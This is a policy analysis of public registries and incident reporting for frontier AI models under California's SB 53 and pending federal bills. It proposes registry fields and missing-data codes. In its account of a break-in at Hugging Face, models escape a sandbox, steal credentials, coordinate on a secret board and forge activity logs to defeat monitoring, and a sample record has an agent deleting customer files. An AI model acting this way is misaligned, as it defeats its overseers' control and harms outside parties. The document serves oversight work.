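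Because companies must file before launch, the Chinese list gives researchers a reasonable count of the services that can legally operate. It doesn't include the results of the security assessments, services the regulator rejected, or anything that happened after launch. It also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and the best-documented frontier incident so far began with such a model.

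### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and was running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

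SB 53 played no part in how the intrusion at Hugging Face was detected, handled or disclosed. The public first heard about it from Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, shut it down and described it in a post on July 16. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test some days later, and then announced that its models were responsible. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

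Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. The threshold is the legal definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face break-in |
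|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury | No known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | Nothing close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but there were no known injuries |
| A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | Open to argument |

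To meet the deception test, the deception must also have happened outside an "evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and show "materially increased catastrophic risk". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED may read the exclusion too broadly, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking.

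There was also some evidence of deception. In late August the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the agents, the copies of the models that had been working on the test. According to Mission Local's account of the findings, about 1,200 agents found a secret message board, about 700 joined the attack, and agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The forged logs look like an attempt to defeat monitoring. Whether they show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe is a judgment call, and SB 53 doesn't define "materially". Snow's answer may still have been right, but he gave it before the report came out.

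The office later told Mission Local that the legislature had not meant the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is fair, since the office would get too many reports if the law covered every phishing email. But this hack was more serious, because the developer had lost control of its models and they had broken into another company. A definition that excludes such a case mainly covers disasters, so it will miss most of the warnings that come before them.

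The definition also limits what outsiders can learn about compliance. A developer that decides an event falls short of the threshold files nothing and doesn't have to record its reasons. Even if the public could read every incident report, it couldn't tell whether a developer that filed nothing had carefully considered whether to report an event or had never considered it.

### What voluntary disclosure left out

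Because no law required a public account, OpenAI set the terms of the one that exists. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded to the warning signs. Their report describes in detail what the agents did, but readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner.

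OpenAI still deserves some credit for letting the investigators in when it didn't have to. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' systems, but it's impossible to say how many companies have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. Around the same time, Reuters tied OpenAI to an incident in May that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these cases either.

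*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 21 OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

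This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, but possibly not much else. The same week it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI revealed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model had defeated OpenAI's own controls, but posting on a public website doesn't necessarily bypass anyone else's, so OpenAI's wording might not cover such an escape unless the model also attacked an outsider. A wider definition wouldn't make any of the reports public either, because a separate provision exempts them from records requests.

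California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not need an incident report to sue OpenAI over the break-in on November 16. He called it one of "80 known incidents", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. OpenAI responds that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. No public registry lets a researcher look up the 80 incidents Bonta cites, see which companies were involved or check what the incidents have in common.

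### Checking what developers publish

Frameworks and transparency reports are easier to check because the promise and the result are both public. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compared the two and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits it to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model is supposed to get a risk tier from one to three in each category, and the tier determines the safeguards.

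OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The three releases should have produced 12 tiers, one for each of the four categories per release. The system cards contained none of them and had no sections for the four categories.

OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". It calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

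That answer is reasonable for cyber risk, where the two frameworks overlap and the system card gives a result. It is much less convincing for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately. But whenever a large developer releases a new model, SB 53 requires it to summarize the assessments it did under its framework and their results. If OpenAI did the assessment and left it out, the transparency report was probably incomplete. If it did no assessment, it probably broke its own framework, which is itself a violation. A court might accept that the older evaluations were the same assessments under different names, at least for some categories.

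Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Developers write their own frameworks, and the Midas Project's method makes it easier to catch a company that promises four specific ratings than one that promises to "consider" the risks. If publishing precise commitments mainly leads to accusations, developers will have a reason to write vaguer ones.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, avoids this by scoring every company on the same 100 indicators of what it discloses about its flagship model. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the lower average doesn't necessarily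 mean that individual companies had become more secretive.

The Index measures how much companies disclose, not whether they comply with SB 53, which wasn't yet in force when that edition came out. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing use and the effects of their models after release. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report to cover any of those, so a developer could meet every requirement of the law and still score badly. The Midas Project complements the Index by checking whether a company did what it had promised.

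Incident reporting has no equivalent of either check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's logic as trusting companies to manage the risks while government bodies verify their claims. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. So far the state has relied on companies to report incidents and on victims such as Hugging Face to notice them.

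### Two proposed federal registries

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but two pending bills would create public registries. They would list different things.

The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would require large developers to register with a new official in the Commerce Department, according to her office's July 2026 *Section-by-Section Summary*. Large developers would be those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The department would maintain a public registry of the developers that had filed, and would also receive their incident reports and redacted copies of their yearly audits. Companies would still publish their own transparency reports.

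The bill defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. According to the summary, loss of control counts even if nobody is killed or injured. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have qualified, though the report would have gone to the government, not in the registry.

Trahan has revised the bill since July. The original version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting. That has apparently changed, because Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of the leading federal proposals, including Trahan's, would override stronger state laws. If the bill passed in that form, a developer could have to file with the federal government as well as with California, New York and Illinois, and researchers might be able to compare the company's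 filings.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, would list models instead, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards, would run a public registry of frontier models, and companies would have to register each model before putting it on the market. They would also have to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. The fine King & Spalding describes, at least $100,000 a day, is for withholding that access.

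Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than how much computing went into it. A model would qualify if it performs well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose serious risks to national security, the economy or public safety. This is arguably a better way to find dangerous models, since a small, efficient model can be more capable than a large one. But the evaluations used to apply the definition would change over time, so a model could count as frontier one year and not the next. Researchers measuring compliance would need to know which version of the tests was in use when each model came out.

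With a registry of developers, researchers could see which companies owe a framework and an audit, and count how many had published one. With a registry of models, they could do the same for transparency reports, because every release should have one. Neither registry would include models that a company only uses internally, unless a developer chose to register one early. The bills may not become law, and King & Spalding consider Warner's package unlikely to pass in its current form before this Congress ends.

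## The fields a frontier AI registry would need

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which predates both federal bills, proposed that national governments keep a registry of frontier models, as many already do for drugs, pesticides and nuclear material. Its detailed plan is a good starting point because it gives a reason for every field it includes and for most of those it leaves out. But the plan's purpose is to inform governments, and people outside government who want to check a developer's filings need other information.

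### A registry for officials

The registry would help officials follow what the most capable models can do, show which models a rule applies to, support new rules, and build technical expertise in government. It should require only information that serves those purposes. McKernon and colleagues don't want to combine it with licenses or mandatory standards, and they want its format to match other countries' so that developers don't have to repeat the same work.

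A developer would register a model before giving the public access to it. The entry would include:

- the developer's legal name, registration number and contact details
- the model's name, status (on the market or recalled) and release date
- the license, and whether the public can get the weights, training data or code
- the number of parameters, in total and active during use, to within 10 percent
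- the computing operations used in training and later tuning, to within 10 percent
- the amount of training data, to within 5 percent, and its types, such as text or genetic data
- a general description of the architecture
- the total capacity of the developer's hardware, and any cloud provider
- the security measures that protect the weights, data and code
- the methods and results of any evaluations the developer has run
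- the model's main purpose and any major alternative uses
- what the developer monitors after release, and what triggers a response

McKernon's team left out the locations of data centers, which could help saboteurs, and the sources of training data, which developers would fight to keep private. They also wouldn't require any particular evaluation, because they considered the available tests too immature.

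A model would qualify if its developer trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations or 10^14 tokens (word fragments or similar units of data), or if at least 10^12 parameters are active when it runs. The threshold would be lower, at 10^23 operations, for models that specialize in dangerous fields such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, which would cover small specialist models that fall outside California's law.

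To limit paperwork, developers could group similar versions into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the highest figure in its family by about 20 percent in size, computing operations, training data or score on a test of some dangerous ability. Developers would report only the names of other versions. Twice a year, they would confirm or correct their entries.

Only approved officials could read the entries, but the public could look up whether a developer had registered a model, and businesses would have to check this before using one. The plan includes a description of how the developer would handle incidents, but no incident reports.

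This secrecy fits the plan's purpose. Officials can ask the developer about a confusing entry, and keeping the registry confidential avoids a dispute over trade secrets that could delay it for years.

### What an outside auditor would lack

If a government published every entry in full, auditors would learn how large each model was. They couldn't tell whether the developer had filed on time, because the entries include a release date but no deadline or filing date. They also couldn't calculate how often a model causes harm, because the entries don't cover incidents or usage, or tell whether officials had ever questioned an entry.

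The family rule would hide many changes. If each of five new versions used 15 percent more computing operations than the one before, none would need a full entry, but the last would use about twice as many as the original (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01).

A model's behavior can also change with little or no growth. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, OpenAI suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. The model's name stayed the same, and probably none of the plan's size measures changed by 20 percent. Anyone comparing complaints from before and after the update would need to know there were two versions.

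The table groups the additional fields by the question they would help an auditor answer, and pairs each question with a failure in an existing registry.

| Group of fields | Question for an auditor | Failure in an existing registry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Which model and version is this about? | The FDA's AI list has 1,614 rows for about 1,195 devices |
| Coverage | Who has to file, and why? | New York employers decide privately whether the hiring law covers them |
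| Dates | Was each filing on time? | ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't show which trials must post results |
| Evaluations | What did the developer test, and how? | For 180 of 903 AI devices, the documents don't specify whether there was a clinical study |
| Safeguards and release | What did the developer do about the results? | Official documents explain the FDA's decision for only 46 of 903 AI devices |
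| Usage | How often does harm occur per use? | The US road safety regulator collects crashes but not mileage |
| Incidents | What went wrong, in which version, and when? | Researchers could link no adverse event reports to 26 of 40 recalled AI devices |
| Regulator's work | Has anyone checked? | The FDA's list doesn't include refusals |

### Versions, coverage and dates

The registry should give each model a permanent number and each version a suffix. The FDA's database of unique identifiers for medical devices already records models and versions. Any change to an AI model's weights, safeguards or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) should count as a new version. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, xAI's Grok chatbot began bringing up an alleged genocide of white South Africans in unrelated conversations.

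Developers adjust these instructions often, so a full entry for each change would be excessive. A dated line in a public change log, with the version number and a short description, would be enough. Ezell's team already recommend that developers keep such logs for investigators.

Version numbers are of little use if the people who report problems can't see them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most of the forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text. Developers should therefore display the registry number wherever people use the model, so that people can copy it into a report.

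Each entry should also give the reason the law covers the model, chosen from a short list such as the number of computing operations or designation by a regulator. The exact number of operations can stay confidential. A large developer that considers a new model exempt would file a one-line entry giving its reason.

The most contentious date is the first internal use. McKernon's team rejected early registration for now because developers would have to file for many models they never release and the early information would be unreliable. They accepted that a model could cause harm before release. The Hugging Face break-in has since made the case for early registration much stronger. At first internal use, a developer could file only its name, the model's number, the reason for coverage and the date, then add the other fields at release.

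"Internal use" would need a careful definition. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a definition limited to employees' everyday work would have missed them. A better trigger would be the first time a model can run code or use tools, including in a test.

The registry's software should calculate each filing's due date and display it next to the date the filing arrived. Outsiders could then measure lateness without working out the law's deadlines themselves.

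### Evaluations and the decision to release

California already requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, but a summary can omit details needed to interpret a test score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, developers would report the exact model version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the number of runs, and the results that would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

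A registry would need to record whether the model refused questions and which version of a test it took, because either can change what a result means. A model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and a reader who doesn't know about the refusals may conclude that the model knows little. When OpenAI evaluated its o3 model, it wanted a harder and more realistic test, so it changed a public benchmark of laboratory questions from multiple choice to open-ended. A registry that recorded only the benchmark's name would mix results from two different tests.

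A registry would need to record when each threshold was set, because a developer that chooses a threshold after seeing the result can always pass. If the threshold is sensitive, the developer can publish in advance a hash of the document that states it. A hash is a short code computed from the document that changes if anyone edits it, so when the developer later reveals the document, anyone can check that it matches. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, recommends mechanisms of this kind. It also recommends disclosing any evaluations that went unreported and any results from versions other than the released one.

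The registry could expose unreported tests by requiring developers to list each evaluation when it starts, as researchers do with clinical trials. If a developer starts ten evaluations and reports six, the other four remain visible as open entries. Developers test models constantly during training, so the rule should cover only the evaluations that a developer commits to in its safety framework.

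The entry should also show who ran the test and what they had to work with. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much auditors gain from access to a model's internal workings, from more queries and from more computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each resource in three experiments:

- To estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access.
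- To catch a developer that passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by large language models, seeing a single internal layer made most of the difference.

The first two experiments used small models the team had trained, so the results may not carry over to frontier systems. Still, the results are a good reason to record all of an auditor's resources, because which ones matter depends on the task.

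A field that recorded only whether an outside audit took place would have made the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in look more thorough than it was. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they couldn't query the main model involved. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of assurance for audits, with level 2 equivalent to what financial auditors call "reasonable assurance" and level 4 the highest. Recording the level would make the registry easy to search, but each entry should also give the details of access and time.

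For the release decision, the registry should have a fixed field for each risk category in the developer's own framework, so that a missing rating would appear as an empty field. The Midas Project had to go through three system cards to establish that OpenAI had left out 12 risk ratings.

McCaslin's team also recommend reporting how long the developer had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) suggests giving each claim in a system card its own identifier, linked to the evidence for it. If a later audit undermined the evidence, the registry could mark that claim as revised without changing the rest of the card.

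### Usage, incidents and the regulator's work

Developers should report usage every quarter in a unit that suits the product, such as conversations for a chatbot or tasks for an agent. To estimate chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues relied on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Google had published no such figure for Gemini by May 2026.

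Developers may regard exact usage totals as a trade secret, but a broad range would be enough. If a developer reports between 100 and 300 million conversations, the incident rate is uncertain by a factor of three, which is precise enough to reveal a tenfold difference between two products. However, usage is a poor denominator for deliberate misuse. Mengesha's team point out that attackers don't announce themselves and that failed attacks go unreported.

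Europe's incident reporting forms are more thorough than California's. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers high-risk AI systems, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes a separate form for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the Commission distinguishes the dates on which an incident started, ended and came to light, but doesn't formally define them. The end date could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped, and a registry should have a separate field for each of those days. The paper also recommends that people mark what they enter as known, estimated or unknown, and that the authority give the first report a number so that follow-up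 and final reports can refer to it.

Final reports need their own due date. Early reports often lack detail for good reasons, but in MAUDE a code for "insufficient information" can stay forever. A due date would let outsiders count the investigations that were never finished. The EU AI Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events* already calls for developers to track serious incidents and report possible corrective measures.

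It would also be useful to record who noticed the problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If outsiders discover most of a developer's incidents, as Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's, the developer's monitoring is probably weak.

Experts disagree about whether developers should have to report near misses. Near misses reveal problems before anyone gets hurt, but reporting them all could overwhelm a small agency with paperwork. The EU requires reports only of serious incidents. A quarterly count would be a workable compromise. Each developer would report how many near misses it had recorded, even if there were none, and describe only those in which a model got past a safeguard. A zero would show that the developer had recorded none, rather than failed to file.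 A high count shouldn't be held against a developer, since it may come from better monitoring.

The regulator should file records too. Researchers had to make a freedom of information request to find out how many warnings the FDA had sent about missing trial results. A frontier registry should list each formal query, inspection and penalty with its date, subject and outcome, including queries and inspections that found nothing wrong. Otherwise, readers can't tell a developer that officials examined and cleared from one they never examined. The regulator could withhold the details of open cases as long as it published how many there were.

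### Codes for missing information

Some entries will be blank even if the registry's fields are well chosen, and the FDA's decision summaries show how little a researcher can learn from a blank. The registry should therefore reject an empty field unless the developer selects a code explaining why it is empty.

| Code | What must accompany it | How an auditor counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Not done | A reason, if the law or the developer's framework calls for the work | Due, but missing |
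| Done, withheld | The legal ground, and who outside the company has seen the result | Done, but not public |
| Not applicable | A reason from a fixed list | Outside the total |
| Not yet due | The due date, which the software fills in | Outside the total until that date |

Suppose a registry has 50 models and a field for an outside test of hacking ability. The field has results for 20 models. Another 8 are marked "not done", 6 "done, withheld", 4 "not applicable" and 9 "not yet due", and 3 are overdue with no code. Excluding the models marked "not applicable" or "not yet due" leaves 37 for which the test was due. Of these, at least 26 were tested (70 percent), and developers published the results for 20 (54 percent). Without the codes, a researcher would know only that 20 of 50 models had a public result, and the share tested could be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

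Developers will be most tempted to misuse the code "not applicable", because it removes a model from the total, so the regulator should check a random sample of those entries. When a test is optional, developers must also be able to choose "not done" without penalty, or they will have a reason to choose a different code.

For withheld information, the registry could borrow California's rule that developers must justify their redactions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers also show hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers would still not see those details but would know that someone outside the company had seen them.

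The registry should have a separate code, "unknown", for facts the developer can't establish, such as the exact day an incident began. When Longpre's team tested early versions of their reporting form with security researchers, the researchers identified the lack of "unknown" options as a problem.

There is some evidence that people fill in required fields and skip the rest. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 automatically generated records describing models on Hugging Face. Every record had the required fields, but only 39 percent had information about datasets, and fields for limitations and safety were mostly missing. Requiring a field doesn't guarantee a useful entry, though, as many of the records had descriptions that didn't mean much.

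### Downloads and history

Anyone should be able to download the whole registry as one file. The OECD's incident monitor doesn't allow this, so Mengesha's team had to download results in batches of up to 100, changing the date range each time, and then combine them.

The fields also need fixed names. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found 947 different section names in the documents that developers publish about their models. Usage information appeared under 97 names, and license information under 8. A researcher comparing models has to match these names by hand or with software that makes mistakes.

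The file should contain every past value of every field, along with the date and reason for each change. A developer then couldn't make a late incident report look on time by quietly changing the discovery date. Entries for withdrawn models should stay in the file.

### One complete record

The table shows a record for an invented model, Heron 3, as it might stand on October 15, 2027. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is California's, and the other deadlines are invented. "Required" means at least one jurisdiction already requires the information from AI developers or will by 2027, even if only officials see it. "Partly" means a rule covers some of the field or only some products. "New" means none of the rules in the United States, the EU or China described earlier appears to require it.

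| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Larkfield AI | Required |
| Model and version | LF-0007.2 (July update; replaces LF-0007.1) | Partly |
| Reason for coverage | Over 10^26 operations | Partly |
| First internal use | February 3, 2027 | New |
| Release | May 10; this version July 20 | Required |
| Transparency report | Due May 10; filed May 14 | Partly |
| Report on July update | Not applicable (change not substantial) | New |
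| Evaluations started | 2 | New |
| Hacking test | Version 2.1 of the test; 50 runs on LF-0007.1 | Partly |
| Threshold | 20% of attacks succeed (set April 1) | Partly |
| Result | 12% with safeguards on; 34% with them off | Partly |
| Tester and access | Outside laboratory; 10 days; 5,000 queries; outputs only | Partly |
| Biological weapons test | Done, withheld (public safety); seen by a government institute | Partly |
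| Loss-of-control test | Not done (not in the developer's framework) | Partly |
| Safeguards at release | Filter that blocks hacking requests | Partly |
| Claim 1 | With the filter on, under 20% of attacks succeed; based on the hacking test | New |
| Time from last result to release | 4 days | New |
| Conversations | May–June: 100–300 million; July–September: not yet due (October 31) | New |
| Incident 1 | LF-0007.2, working as an agent, deleted a customer's files | Partly |
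| Date of incident | August 2 (estimated) | Required |
| Discovery | August 20, by the customer | Partly |
| Incident report | Due September 4; filed September 9 | Partly |
| Cause and fix | Not yet due (November 8) | Required |
| Near misses | April–June: 14; July–September: not yet due (October 31) | New |
| Regulator's queries | September 15, about the late incident report; closed October 1 with a warning | New |
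| Inspections | None | New |
| Change history | 11 changes, each with a date and reason | New |

An auditor can see at once that Larkfield filed its transparency report four days late and its incident report five days late. The regulator asked about the incident report but apparently overlooked the transparency report. The incident went unnoticed for 18 days, and a customer found it before the company did.

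The evaluation fields show a more serious problem. The outside laboratory tested the May version, but the incident involved the July version, which nobody had tested because Larkfield judged the change too small to matter. A regulator could now ask whether that judgment was right.

Claim 1 is also weaker than it looks. Six successful attacks in 50 runs is a rate of 12 percent, but the 95 percent interval is about 6 to 24 percent, so the true rate could be above the threshold. The model clearly exceeded the threshold with the safeguards off, so Larkfield's case for release depends on the filter. Larkfield had only four days after the last result to consider that.

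Nobody can calculate an incident rate for the July version until the usage figure arrives at the end of October, and the cause of the deletion isn't due until November. The record also can't show whether Larkfield had incidents it never reported.

### How short the list could be

The sample record has 27 fields, within the 20 to 30 that *AI Transparency Atlas* proposes for a shared core of model documentation. It leaves out several fields that McKernon's team wanted, including the number of parameters, the architecture and the hardware. Officials may have uses for these fields, but outsiders don't need them to check a developer's filings.

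There is still a reasonable case for a shorter list. Longpre and colleagues compared reporting systems that had between 7 and 53 fields. People who submit reports wanted simple forms, while the organizations that receive them wanted detail, so the team settled on six required fields, with up to 30 in the full version. That compromise suits volunteers, who can give up halfway through a form, better than companies with a legal duty to file and more than $500 million in revenue.

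For large developers, the better argument for a short form is data quality. A long form encourages filler, such as the "insufficient information" code in device makers' reports. The regulator must also be able to explain and defend its definition of every field, and a new agency can do that properly for only a limited number.

A minimum set should favor information that nobody could recover later from another source. Evaluation results usually appear in a system card, so a link to the card would do at first. The date on which a company discovered an incident may exist only in its own files. On that basis, ten fields would be enough to start with:

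1. the developer
2. the model and version number
3. the reason the law covers the model
4. the date of first internal use
5. the release date
6. the due date, filing date and a link for each required document
7. the version involved in each incident
8. the dates on which each incident happened, came to light and reached the regulator
9. usage in each quarter, as a band
10. the regulator's queries and inspections, with their outcomes

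The missing-data codes, the bulk download and the change history would apply to all ten fields. With this set, outsiders could measure late and missing filings, calculate rough incident rates and see whether the regulator was checking. They would still have to read system cards by hand to compare evaluations, as researchers do with the FDA's decision summaries.

If legislators had to cut more fields, they should start with usage, because researchers can sometimes estimate it from surveys and company statements. Version numbers and due dates should be the last to go, since most of the other checks depend on them. Legislators could add the evaluation fields a year or two after the registry opens, but the law should set the date from the start, because the records on Hugging Face suggest that optional fields tend to stay empty.

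## Secrecy, false entries and cost in a public registry

A public registry of frontier models would publish facts that developers now keep private, and it would depend on those developers to enter them truthfully. There are serious objections to both features and to the cost.

### Information that could help attackers or competitors

McKernon and colleagues make a good case for keeping their proposed registry confidential at first. Capability test results could show malicious actors how to misuse a model or get around its safeguards. A list of people with access to the model could help thieves, and figures on its size and computing could help competitors or encourage a race to the next milestone. A confidential registry would also be quicker to set up.

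The invented record for Heron 3 would help someone decide which company's model to steal, because it shows that the model's attacks succeed 12 percent of the time with safeguards on and 34 percent with them off.

Most of what outsiders need to check compliance, such as due dates, filing dates and version numbers, is of little use to an attacker. The date of first internal use is more sensitive because it would reveal a new model to competitors months before launch. The regulator could collect that date on time but publish it only when the developer releases the model, or after a year if the model is still unreleased.

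Some registries already keep part of their contents confidential. McKernon's team give the example of the EU's chemicals register, which publishes a substance's classification and labeling but not its full composition. A frontier AI registry could have three levels of access. The table shows how they would apply to a hacking test whose result the developer has withheld from the public.

| Reader | What the reader sees | What the reader can check |
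|---|---|---|
| Anyone | That the developer did the test, the due date, the filing date and the legal ground for withholding the result | Whether filings are late or missing |
| Vetted researchers | The result, the method and the version tested | Whether the result supports the decision to release |
| The regulator | Everything, including the test questions and logs | Whether the result is genuine |

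Someone other than the developer should decide who counts as a vetted researcher, because a developer could exclude its critics. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators approve researchers for access to data from the largest online platforms.

The federal FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their transparency reports to protect trade secrets, "risk-prevention mechanisms", cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the July 2026 summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The phrase "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worryingly broad, because it could cover most descriptions of a model's safeguards. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside verifier unredacted material at any time. The summary doesn't mention access for other researchers, so a university team would apparently see only what the public sees.

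### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Recent negotiations between AI companies and outside evaluators show that the middle level of access is hard to arrange without a law. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to another.

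The fear of exposing secrets is reasonable, but the secrets can be the same facts that a reader needs. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing power as commercially sensitive, yet it also determines whether the law covers a model.

Both companies described narrower demands to Reuters, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details but doesn't want to approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts. Two days after the Reuters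 story, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results.

In November OpenAI began pilots with four organizations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive. Under one agreement, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete report will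 go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the agreement doesn't provide for sending it to a government.

A registry should copy one feature of the agreement. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI declined, and it can disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers will know that material is missing and whether the evaluators think it matters, even though they can't see it.

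The alternative is to let officials read everything and trust them to act on it. The US government's recent record makes that arrangement harder to accept. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House doesn't plan to publish its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing Wall Street Journal reporting, says officials have also told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to pause its public reports on models. There may be good security reasons for both decisions, but they leave outsiders unable to judge how closely officials are examining the models.

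### Complete records that are untrue

A developer could also fill in every field but lie in some of them. Larkfield, the developer of Heron 3, entered August 20 as the day it learned of an incident, which made its report five days late. If it had known since August 3, the report was 22 days late, and nobody could tell that from the registry.

The experiment by Goyal and colleagues on swapped answers shows how hard it is to catch false answers from outside. A simulated dishonest developer replaced a small yes-or-no model's answer with its answer to a different input, chosen to be as similar as possible to the original while producing the opposite answer. The auditor had to tell the swapped answers from the honest ones.

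When the auditor saw only the model's final answer, it scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. More queries and computing power didn't help. Seeing the raw score behind the answer added 0.08 on average. Seeing the internal layer closest to the output added another 0.06, and seeing the layer closest to the input added another 0.05.

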